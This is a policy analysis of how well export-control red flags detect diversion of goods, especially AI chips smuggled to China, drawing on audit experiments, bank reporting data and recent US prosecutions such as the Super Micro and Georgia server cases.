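Firms in offshore centres asked for identification more often than firms in rich countries, despite the reputation of tax havens. American firms rarely answered, but 274 of the 660 that did required no identification. In several countries that license and regulate these firms, they almost always asked for it. The researchers took this as evidence that regulation works, which is plausible, but they did not assign regulation at random, and those countries may differ in other ways.

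A decade later the researchers repeated the experiment with about 5,400 approaches. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the two rounds. The published percentages do not add up exactly to 100:

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
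| Uncertified identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10, which means anonymous companies had become slightly easier to get, even though governments had tightened their rules on company ownership in the meantime. Findley and colleagues caution that the change is small and that the second list of firms differed from the first, but it is still hard to see any improvement in the figures.

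Some of this carries over to exports. Like a company-formation firm, an exporter has to judge a stranger from a few messages, loses money by refusing and bears little of the harm if the customer is lying. A buyer can approach many exporters as easily as many company-formation firms. A smuggler who can buy an anonymous company for a few hundred dollars can also use it as the customer on an export order, and an exporter that checks only whether the customer exists will find a genuine registration.

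Other parts of the experiment apply less well to AI chips. A buyer can set up a new company cheaply and the seller never has to visit it, whereas the maker of an expensive machine may negotiate for months, then install the machine and service it for years. Many of the firms were in countries that did not regulate their trade, while an American exporter faces large penalties. The experiment also ended with the emails, so some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. The results are therefore a better guide to distributors who sell standard parts online than to a server maker negotiating a large contract.

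The same researchers later tested banks, which are more heavily regulated. They sent over 15,000 emails to roughly 5,000 banks asking for corporate accounts, according to PoliSciData's *Global Experiment*, a summary of their 2025 article. The banks responded only slightly to risk. Offers of more business made no measurable difference, which suggests that closely supervised firms may be harder to tempt even if they are not much better at recognising danger.

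### Western parts in Russian weapons

In 2022 the US government began to rely on banks to help find illegal exports to Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February, the United States and its allies banned sales to Russia of a wide range of technology, including many ordinary electronic parts. In August, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and military systems contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components. Russian factories had probably bought many of them before the ban.

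BIS, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom then drew up the Common High Priority List, which lists by customs code the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. By February 2024 it had 50 codes in four tiers, with integrated circuits at the top. A customs code is much easier to use than a technical description because a freight company can read it off a form without knowing what the part does. A bank, however, may see only the payment and no code.

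The list is used together with red flags. In June 2022 BIS and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, issued a joint alert asking banks to look for red flags of illegal exports to Russia. They added more in May 2023. One was a customer that traded in the priority goods and was founded after the invasion of Ukraine in a country outside the allied coalition. Another was an established customer that began receiving such goods only after the invasion. BIS later used the same before-and-after comparison in its red flags for advanced chips.

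American banks file suspicious-activity reports with FinCEN when a payment looks doubtful. The alerts asked them to include a specific phrase in any report about evasion of export controls, so that officials could find it among the millions received each year. In September 2023 FinCEN published an analysis of 333 such reports filed between June 2022 and July 2023. They covered almost $1 billion of suspicious transactions, many of them linked to electronics and to companies in places such as China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

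The alerts produced information that BIS would otherwise have struggled to find. BIS officials have said they used some of the reports to open investigations, advance existing ones and add companies to the Entity List. But the $1 billion is a total of suspected payments, some of them probably innocent, and not the value of goods stopped. The banks could also have filed a report after the parts had arrived.

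Trade figures are a better test of whether fewer parts reached Russia. Russian imports fell sharply just after the invasion, then recovered as traders found routes through third countries. In January 2024 the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, and an international working group on sanctions estimated that Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their level before the sanctions. They put the fall at about 29 per cent for a broader group of components that the military needed. These estimates measure value, and smuggled parts tend to cost more, so the number of parts may have fallen further.

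Shipments declined more clearly in 2024. According to Commerce Department figures reported by Reuters, shipments of priority goods to Russia from January to May were 28 per cent lower than a year earlier through Hong Kong and 19 per cent lower through mainland China. In December 2023 President Biden had signed an executive order threatening foreign banks with sanctions if they handled payments for Russia's military industry, and several Chinese banks then became much more reluctant to deal with Russian customers.

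The timing suggests that bans and threats had more effect than red flags. The first fall, in early 2022, coincided with the new bans, but many Western companies also decided to leave Russia then. The recovery continued after the June 2022 alert. The second fall followed the threat against foreign banks, which did not have to file reports with FinCEN but needed access to the dollar.

Timing cannot show whether the red flags had an effect, because governments were changing several policies at once and no comparable country received the bans without the alerts. Red flags may have slowed the recovery. They may also have contributed to the second fall, since the published signs and customs codes would help a foreign bank afraid of sanctions decide which payments to refuse.

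## How much can a red flag prove?

A red flag works like a medical test for a condition that the doctor cannot see directly. The result carries some information, but some sick patients pass the test and some healthy ones fail it. Four numbers determine how much a seller can learn from a sign:

- the hit rate, or the share of diversions in which the sign appears;
- the false-alarm rate, or the share of honest orders in which it appears;
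- the base rate, or the share of all orders that are diversions;
- the likelihood ratio, or the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a server maker receives 10,000 orders, and 100 of them are diversions. A red flag appears in 80 per cent of the diversions and 10 per cent of the legitimate orders. These figures are invented.

| | Sign appears | Sign does not appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
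| Diversions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest orders | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All orders | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,070 orders with the sign, 80 are diversions, or about 7.5 per cent. This share is far below the 80 per cent hit rate because honest orders outnumber diversions by 99 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than hits.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the seller sees the sign, the odds of a diversion are 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives odds of 8 to 99, or about 7.5 per cent. A single sign would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to make the odds even. If it appeared in 80 per cent of diversions, it would have to appear in fewer than 1 in 100 honest orders. That is a demanding standard for a sign meant to show "high probability", the EAR's test for knowledge.

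The base rate matters just as much. If 1 order in 1,000 is a diversion, an order with the same sign has a 0.8 per cent chance of being one. If 1 in 10 is, the chance is 47 per cent. An order with the sign is therefore much less likely to be a diversion if the seller supplies well-known universities than if it sells to new resellers in a smuggling hub. Neither company is likely to know its own base rate.

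The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Calibrating the Crosshairs* (2024), a guide for banks, also discusses how "distinctive" a red flag is. Its example of a broad red flag is that a company was founded after the invasion of Ukraine in a country outside the allied coalition. A search for such companies would return a very large number, few of them smugglers. The guide recommends using this red flag only for customers already under investigation, among whom smugglers are presumably more common.

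BIS considers a few signs much stronger than the rest. Its October 2024 guidance to banks named four that "demonstrate a high probability of evasion" and may be enough to constitute knowledge: a refusal to give details such as the end user, a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list, an address shared with a listed party or known for diversion, and a last-minute change that moves a payment away from a country of concern. A refusal to name the end user may well be that distinctive, but a similar name is more doubtful. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 American banks, screening of payments and accounts against the Treasury's sanctions lists produced true matches at a median rate of 0.00004 per cent. When real matches are that rare, a merely similar name will usually belong to someone else.

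### Signs that occur together

Suppose the server maker also looks for a second sign, which appears in 60 per cent of diversions and 5 per cent of honest orders. If the two signs are independent, 48 of the 80 diversions will also show the second sign, along with about 50 of the 990 honest orders. About 49 per cent of orders with both signs are then diversions.

Two signs are independent if honest customers who show the first are no more likely than other honest customers to show the second, and the same is true of smugglers. Many red flags are not independent. Suppose the first sign is a new company, the second is a missing website, and every customer without a website is also a new company. With the same overall rates as before, 60 diversions and 495 honest orders now show both signs, so only 11 per cent of orders with both are diversions. Half of the honest new companies have no website,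 so a missing website adds little evidence of diversion once the seller knows the company is new. A seller who treated the signs as independent would put the chance of diversion close to 50 per cent instead of 11.

The new Philippine company that ordered 2,000 chips showed several overlapping signs of this kind. Ownership and electricity supply are better second tests for such a buyer, because being new does not explain a hidden parent company or a building with too little power.

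### Measured rates at airports and banks

BIS's lists do not give hit rates or false-alarm rates. The closest measurements come from other kinds of screening.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined a programme in which American airport officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The officers scored the signs, questioned passengers who reached a set score and referred some of them to the police. At 49 airports over two years, they picked out about 61,000 passengers and referred 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365, less than 1 per cent of those picked out.

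A low arrest rate does not prove that the signs were useless, since even a good sign produces mostly false alarms when what it is meant to detect is very rare. GAO's more basic objection was that the programme could not show that its signs worked. Of the 41 signs, 18 were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one of the government's measures of risk, such as carrying false documents, but 20 were more common among other passengers on at least one measure. The Department of Homeland Security disputed this analysis, and GAO considered the underlying data unreliable. GAO also cited reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people detected deception from behaviour about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

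Export red flags mostly concern documents and business facts, which a seller can check more easily than nervousness. But as the airports showed, a sign can seem sensible to experts and still be more common among innocent people than guilty ones, and nobody can tell without counting how often honest people show it.

Banks do keep some counts. The Bank Policy Institute, whose members are banks, found that the 19 banks in its survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the banks that tracked what followed, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19, about 1 alert in 600 led to an inquiry. An inquiry does not establish guilt, and a report without one may still have concerned a real crime. But in interviews for a study described by the National Law Review, heads of financial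 intelligence units, which receive such reports, also estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of reports had no operational value to active investigations.

### What happens when smugglers read the list

BIS publishes its red flags so that sellers can use them, but smugglers can read them too. If smugglers learn to hide the sign in the first example, the share of diversions that show it might fall from 80 to 30 per cent, while honest buyers show it as often as before. Of the 1,020 orders with the sign, 30 would then be diversions, or about 3 per cent, and the other 70 diversions would not show it.

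If the hit rate fell below 10 per cent, the sign would start to suggest that a buyer was honest. A clumsy website, for example, might then suggest an honest start-up, because professional smugglers would have paid for a better one. GAO's undercover buyers of military and dual-use goods have already shown that it takes little to pass as an ordinary customer.

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so criminals split their deposits into smaller sums, a practice called structuring. Among the surveyed banks that recorded alerts by type, 18 per cent of alerts concerned structuring. However, this practice created a new warning sign, because banks also have to add up a customer's cash transactions within a day. According to the US tax agency (IRS, 2026), two-thirds of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025 had a cash report on the main subject, and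 in 89 per cent of those at least one report combined several transactions.

A smuggler can similarly split a large chip order among several front companies. This might create new red flags, such as directors shared by the companies, but each seller normally sees only its own orders. American banks can partly solve this problem by sharing information about suspected money laundering with one another. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered for the scheme that allows this, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

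Smugglers would adapt more slowly if the signs were secret. The airport programme kept its signs secret, and GAO removed the details from its public report. But BIS depends on private sellers to notice the signs, and it could hardly send them all a secret list without smugglers getting a copy. It can still warn selected companies privately through "is informed" notices.

### Sellers lose money by asking

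Penalties are meant to outweigh the profit a seller gives up when it turns a customer away, but they may be too small or too unlikely to do so.

In another invented example, an order is worth $10 million, would earn the seller a profit of $2 million and has a 7.5 per cent chance of being a diversion. If BIS detects one diversion in five and imposes the maximum civil penalty of twice the order's value, a seller that ships without asking questions has an expected penalty of $300,000 and an expected profit of $1.7 million. If asking questions catches every diversion but loses the seller a fifth of its honest customers to faster competitors, its expected profit is $1.48 million. BIS would have to punish more than a third of diversions to make asking more profitable.

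These figures leave out criminal penalties, damage to the seller's reputation and the loss of its right to export, which could change the result for a large company. A seller with more orders than chips also loses little by refusing an order, since another customer will buy the servers. The incentive to ignore red flags should be strongest for small distributors with stock to clear.

Banks face nearly the opposite incentive, because they can usually file a report without giving up the customer. Baer (2017) told Congress that bank compliance officers have "powerful incentives" to file as many reports as possible, to protect themselves if a customer turns out to be a criminal. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows formally that excessive fines for missed cases can make banks report transactions that are less suspicious, so that the larger number of reports carries less information.

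dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, found signs of this in Italy, where new rules in 2009 gave banks more discretion over what to report. Banks began to report on weaker evidence. The share of analysed reports that the authorities dismissed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2008 to 20.7 per cent in 2009, then fell to 4 per cent by 2011, an improvement that the researchers attribute to a new computer system. They point out that Italy punished banks severely for missing a case but had no formal penalty for reporting too much.

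Raising penalties for chip sellers could therefore lead them to turn away more honest buyers, as well as reduce diversions. Inspections may work better. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities, and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, not just more low-quality ones.

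### What a good answer proves

A customer's explanation for a red flag is only useful evidence if honest customers can give it more easily than smugglers can.

In the original example, suppose the seller questions all 1,070 customers who show the sign. Every honest customer gives a plausible answer, and so do 90 per cent of the smugglers. Of the 1,062 customers who answer plausibly, 72 are smugglers, or 6.8 per cent. The seller may feel it has resolved the red flag, but the risk has barely changed from 7.5 per cent.

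Now suppose the seller sends an inspector to the data centre instead, and that 95 per cent of honest customers pass but only 10 per cent of smugglers do. The chance of diversion falls to about 0.8 per cent for customers who pass and rises to about 59 per cent for those who fail. The certificates and attestations that BIS recommends for advanced chips resemble the plausible answer. A site visit is more informative, but it is only a best practice, so a seller can easily skip it.

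Even a strong sign that a customer is hiding something may not reveal what it is. The Intercept (2015) obtained records from the airport programme in which nearly 90 per cent of arrests were for being in the country illegally. The records linked none of those arrested to terrorism, which the programme existed to detect. People involved in the programme said that its checklist drew partly on immigration and drug enforcement, and that undocumented immigrants often showed the same nervousness.

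A chip buyer who is evasive and whose ownership is unclear could be hiding a Chinese parent, a tax scheme or an investor who dislikes publicity. BIS's red flags for advanced chips concern the buyer's identity, address, history and facilities, and none of them shows what the chips will be used to compute. Red flags are therefore better evidence for the headquarters test than for the older catch-alls, which depend on a weapons use.

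### The case for using red flags anyway

A red flag only has to cause what BIS calls "reasonable suspicion", not prove a diversion. A chance of 7.5 per cent is far too low to treat a customer as a smuggler, but it can easily justify an email or a telephone call. In the original example, a seller that questions the 1,070 customers who show the sign will reach 80 of the 100 smugglers, compared with about 11 if it questioned the same number at random. Even after smugglers adapt, the seller will reach 30 of them, about three times as many as by chance. Red flags are therefore useful even if most are false alarms, provided that the seller's questions can distinguish smugglers from honest customers.

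Published lists can also make smuggling more expensive, mainly when the signs on them are expensive to fake. In the model by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, a rational criminal compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because honest people sometimes get reported, which reduces the benefit of obeying the law. If a report costs a smuggler $1 million, the original sign deters schemes worth up to $700,000. After smugglers adapt, it deters only schemes worth up to $200,000 plus the cost of the disguise. A website costs almost nothing, whereas a working data centre with a grid connection could cost millions.

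The last reply is that red flags leave a record for investigators and prosecutors. FinCEN reports that only 11.7 per cent of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a filing from a bank or other business, but 88.6 per cent had at least one filing on the main subject. Much of a report's value may therefore come later, once investigators already have a name. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute takes the 11.7 per cent as evidence that the system does not work. The comparison in the title is too harsh, because the 275 investigations are an estimate for a single agency and most of the 28.7 million filings are routine cash reports. But the 88.6 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many similar people who were never investigated had filings too.

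Exporters leave a less complete record than banks, because if a seller with unresolved concerns drops the sale, BIS may never hear of the customer. The record is most useful against a seller that goes ahead with the sale. Once BIS has published a red flag, the seller can hardly argue that it did not know the flag mattered, and its own emails may show that someone noticed it, as they did at Cadence.

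## How well have red flags worked for sales of AI chips?

Emails, text messages and shipping records also make up most of the public evidence on AI chips, because sellers rarely publish the orders they refuse. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They did not list the cases, but the six below fit the count, with 16 people and one company as defendants.

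Several defendants have pleaded guilty, but most of the claims in the table are still allegations. The A100, H100, H200 and B200 are Nvidia chips, listed from least to most powerful.

| Case | Chips and value | Declared buyer or destination | Published signs that fit | What stopped the deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025: ALX Solutions, two defendants | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | No purchases before October 2022; freight forwarder as final destination | A search and two arrests, after at least 21 shipments |
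| Florida, November 2025: Janford Realtor, four defendants | 400 A100s exported; ten computers with H100s, and 50 H200s, stopped | A property company in Tampa | Recipient in an unrelated business | Law enforcement, at the third and fourth shipments |
| Texas, December 2025: Operation Gatekeeper, three people and one company | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempts | US customers, or customers in countries that needed no licence | Little or no business background | Law enforcement, which seized more than $50 million |
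| New York, March 2026: Super Micro servers, three defendants | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted | A company in Southeast Asia | No capacity for the servers it ordered | A government investigation, after a company audit had failed |
| Georgia, March 2026: three defendants | 750 servers for $170 million, then 500 more; no completed sale | Two companies in Thailand | End user that the chip maker could not verify | Questions from the seller and the chip maker |
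| California, October 2026: Greg Lui, one defendant | Servers worth more than $300 million | Third countries | Possibly an abnormal route | An arrest |

When the Justice Department announced the first five cases, it did not explain what had originally alerted investigators. An agent in the Georgia case praised the partnership between law enforcement and industry, and the FBI thanked private-sector partners for their help in the Lui case. Some sellers may therefore have reported customers, but neither the agent nor the FBI named a seller that did.

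### Who could see the signs?

In the August 2025 case, the red flags were spread across several companies. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, ALX Solutions opened in El Monte, California, shortly after the October 2022 controls and shipped to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The freight companies never paid for the goods; firms in Hong Kong and China did, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. ALX was the exporter, so the freight companies' addresses were on its own paperwork, and its bank could see where the payments came from. A distributor selling chips to ALX inside the United States might have known only that it was a new Californian company with money to spend.

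Of these cases, Janford Realtor comes closest to the red flag of a buyer whose business doesn't fit the order, like a bakery that orders lasers. A property company has no obvious use for 400 AI chips, and the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) adds that Janford never took part in a property deal. But prosecutors allege that its supplier, Brian Raymond, who had an electronics company in Alabama, was part of the conspiracy. If so, the seller best placed to notice the mismatch already knew about the scheme. Whoever sold the chips to Raymond was dealing with an electronics company, whose business did fit the order.

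In Texas, Alan Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) describes more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) traces the chips to a supplier in North Carolina and quotes the local US attorney, who called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". A thin business background is one of BIS's 12 original signs, and a supplier can look for it without technical knowledge. This case is therefore better evidence of a missed red flag than the Florida case, although the supplier may have asked and received false answers.

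The Wire China reports that two other defendants in Operation Gatekeeper, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to have customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. GAO's undercover buyers had earlier used a similar cover story, and it fooled every seller they approached.

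Sellers did not have BIS's list of 11 signs for advanced chips during most of the conduct in the first five cases, because BIS published it only in May 2025. WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025) links the guidance to growing concerns about routes through Southeast Asia. The signs fit these cases well, but a list drawn from the smuggling of those years will naturally fit other cases from the same years. A fairer test would apply it to later orders.

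### When insiders help the buyer

Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips, had a compliance team that reviewed sales and audited a customer's stock. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that people connected to the company worked to deceive that team. The three defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, who ran the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

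Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in its own name, and that the group prepared false records naming the company as the end user. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

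The buyer showed one of the more informative signs on BIS's list. It "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers, according to the indictment as quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A rough calculation suggests how much power the servers would have needed. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers held about 80,000 chips, so $510 million would buy around 16,000. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, those chips need about 24 megawatts, more than twice the level at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny. An honest salesperson could have asked for the buyer's electricity contract, but prosecutors say the defendants were forging the buyer's paperwork, so they could have forged the contract too.

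In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Some of the replicas were used again in December for a Commerce Department inspection. Counting the servers was a weak check. AI servers earn nothing in storage and newer models soon overtake them, so a warehouse full of them should have led the team to ask why they were not running.

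A case outside the American count involves Nvidia staff. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure and also charged Super Micro employees. This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker for illegal exports. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China.

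Red flags have little value if the people handling the sale are on the buyer's side, as some of Cadence's sales staff were. A compliance team can still catch such a deal, but only if it has sources of information other than the sales staff and the customer.

### A $170 million order that fell through

The Georgia case is the best evidence that red flags can work. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company in October 2023 on behalf of a firm in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

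That month, while the hardware company was preparing a compliance review, English asked it to add two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to the email thread. The company replied that Zheng's business was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai firm among the recipients. BIS's lists of red flags don't mention a customer's absence from an email thread, but someone at the company recognised that it mattered. In February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through.

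In April, English tried again with an order for 500 servers, a second Thai company and another signed certificate, but that deal also failed. The Justice Department did not say outright that the seller refused either order. All three defendants are presumed innocent.

The two certificates did not expose the buyer. Text messages show that the group expected to satisfy a seller's questions with little effort. When Kelly passed on a request for details about the company, its customers and its revenue, English replied that they had faked those details weeks earlier. The chip maker's attempt to find the end user itself was a better test, because the group could not control the result so easily. But the first warning came because the buyers carelessly brought a Chinese company into the conversation, and a more careful group would have kept Zheng off the thread.

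The group was also still free to place the second order after the first failed, and the charges came only in March 2026, more than two years after the seller's email. The department did not say whether the seller warned BIS in early 2024.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the hardware company as probably Super Micro. If that is right, Super Micro questioned outsiders about a $170 million order in the same months when, according to the New York indictment, its co-founder was starting to divert servers. The company's checks may have been adequate for outsiders but too weak to stop a member of its board.

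### How many chips reached China anyway?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Part of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers stated averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS warned that the data were patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several brokers may advertise the same chips.

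In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways and blended the results:

- **Diversion.** It added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and scaled them up for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median was about 530,000.
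- **Resale.** It multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely volume of each, and added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median was about 700,000.

The diversion figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, and investigators and journalists detected 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be 250,000. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, it would be 2 million. Epoch AI's central assumption is a rate of about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total also comes from two sources, the Super Micro indictment and reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company still under investigation.

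An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, within Epoch AI's range. This agreement is limited evidence that the figure is right, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's resale method also borrowed from CNAS.

Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including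 direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

Smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the global stock, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, which implies a total stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. If 3 per cent of a seller's orders were diversions, a red flag eight times as likely to appear in a diversion as in a legitimate order would raise the chance of diversion to about 20 per cent.

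Seizures are tiny by comparison. Officials seized $50 million in Operation Gatekeeper. At about $25,000 for an H100, a price that Epoch AI's list of cases supports, that would equal 2,000 chips, or 0.3 per cent of the median estimate. Officials stopped other shipments, but including the ones on record would not raise that share much.

None of these totals measures the effect of red flags directly, because smuggling also depends on what the law forbids. Epoch AI estimates that the volume of smuggled chips tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. BIS issued its new list of red flags in 2025, but in April of that year the US also began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China. Buyers who lost the H20 had more reason to look for smuggled chips. Policy then loosened. CyberScoop reports that on the day prosecutors announced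 Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of the two chip models in the case.

### How much can BIS check?

A seller is less likely to ignore a red flag if it expects officials to check where the goods went. The chip cases suggest that sellers have little reason to expect this. An analyst named Withers told CyberScoop that BIS suffers from "chronic underresourcing", and that a single shipment of high-end chips had cost more than the agency's annual enforcement budget. In the Super Micro case, the $510 million of servers allegedly left for China in about three weeks.

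The Commerce and Justice Departments presented a stronger record in their November statement, reporting that monetary penalties across export-control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. But penalties come only after officials find a violation, and one large settlement such as Cadence's can raise the total greatly. The departments gave no figures for BIS officers abroad, end-use checks or the enforcement budget, which would show more clearly how many buyers BIS can visit.

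The timing of known checks suggests that inspectors often arrive late. The Commerce Department inspected the Super Micro buyer in December 2025, about seven months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone. Prosecutors say the replicas were set up before the inspection, so the buyer's side apparently knew it was coming. BIS opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and made an end-use check with the Singaporean police in June 2025. Investigators may have good reasons to wait, such as gathering evidence quietly or obtaining the host country's consent, but waiting also gives smugglers time to move the goods.

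BIS could compensate for rare inspections by punishing careless sellers severely. In 2025 a BIS official told companies to expect larger penalties where red flags were present or where an exporter had not done enough checking, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say*. The six criminal investigations do not show BIS doing this, because prosecutors accuse the defendants of knowingly taking part in smuggling, and none of the cases is against a chip or server maker that merely overlooked a red flag. A seller could conclude from them that only accomplices get into serious trouble.

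### What Nvidia and the server makers say about their checks

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He said the company had obeyed export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced plans for a compliance officer who would report to both Huang and the board.

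Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers, and those companies sell to distributors, cloud providers and data centres. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, McGuire says Huang argued that Nvidia could not be accountable for which companies its customers sold to. Under the EAR this is only partly true, because a supplier cannot ignore signs that its customer will pass the chips to a forbidden user.

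Nvidia checks some buyers. In the Georgia case, Nvidia or another chip maker tried to find the end user. A broker told reporters about a $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI lists that order's 2,400 chips among alleged diversions, so the inspection apparently did not stop them from being diverted. Nvidia also keeps a "no sell" list. It added Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after BIS investigators had asked for its sales records, so the government seems to have acted first in that case.

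After Sun pleaded guilty, Super Micro pointed out that it was not a defendant. It had already ended Sun's contract and cut ties with Liaw and Chang. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of a Financial Times investigation, describes pictures from Chinese sellers that show servers with Super Micro, Dell and Asus logos. The article found no suggestion that the manufacturers knew of these sales. All three described their policies in general terms, saying that they followed export controls strictly and took action against partners who did not.

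Some sales that look like screening failures are legal. McGuire points out that American rules do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some of these companies later leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A careful seller could confirm that a buyer has a Chinese parent and still complete the sale without a licence, unless the seller had reason to expect an illegal export.

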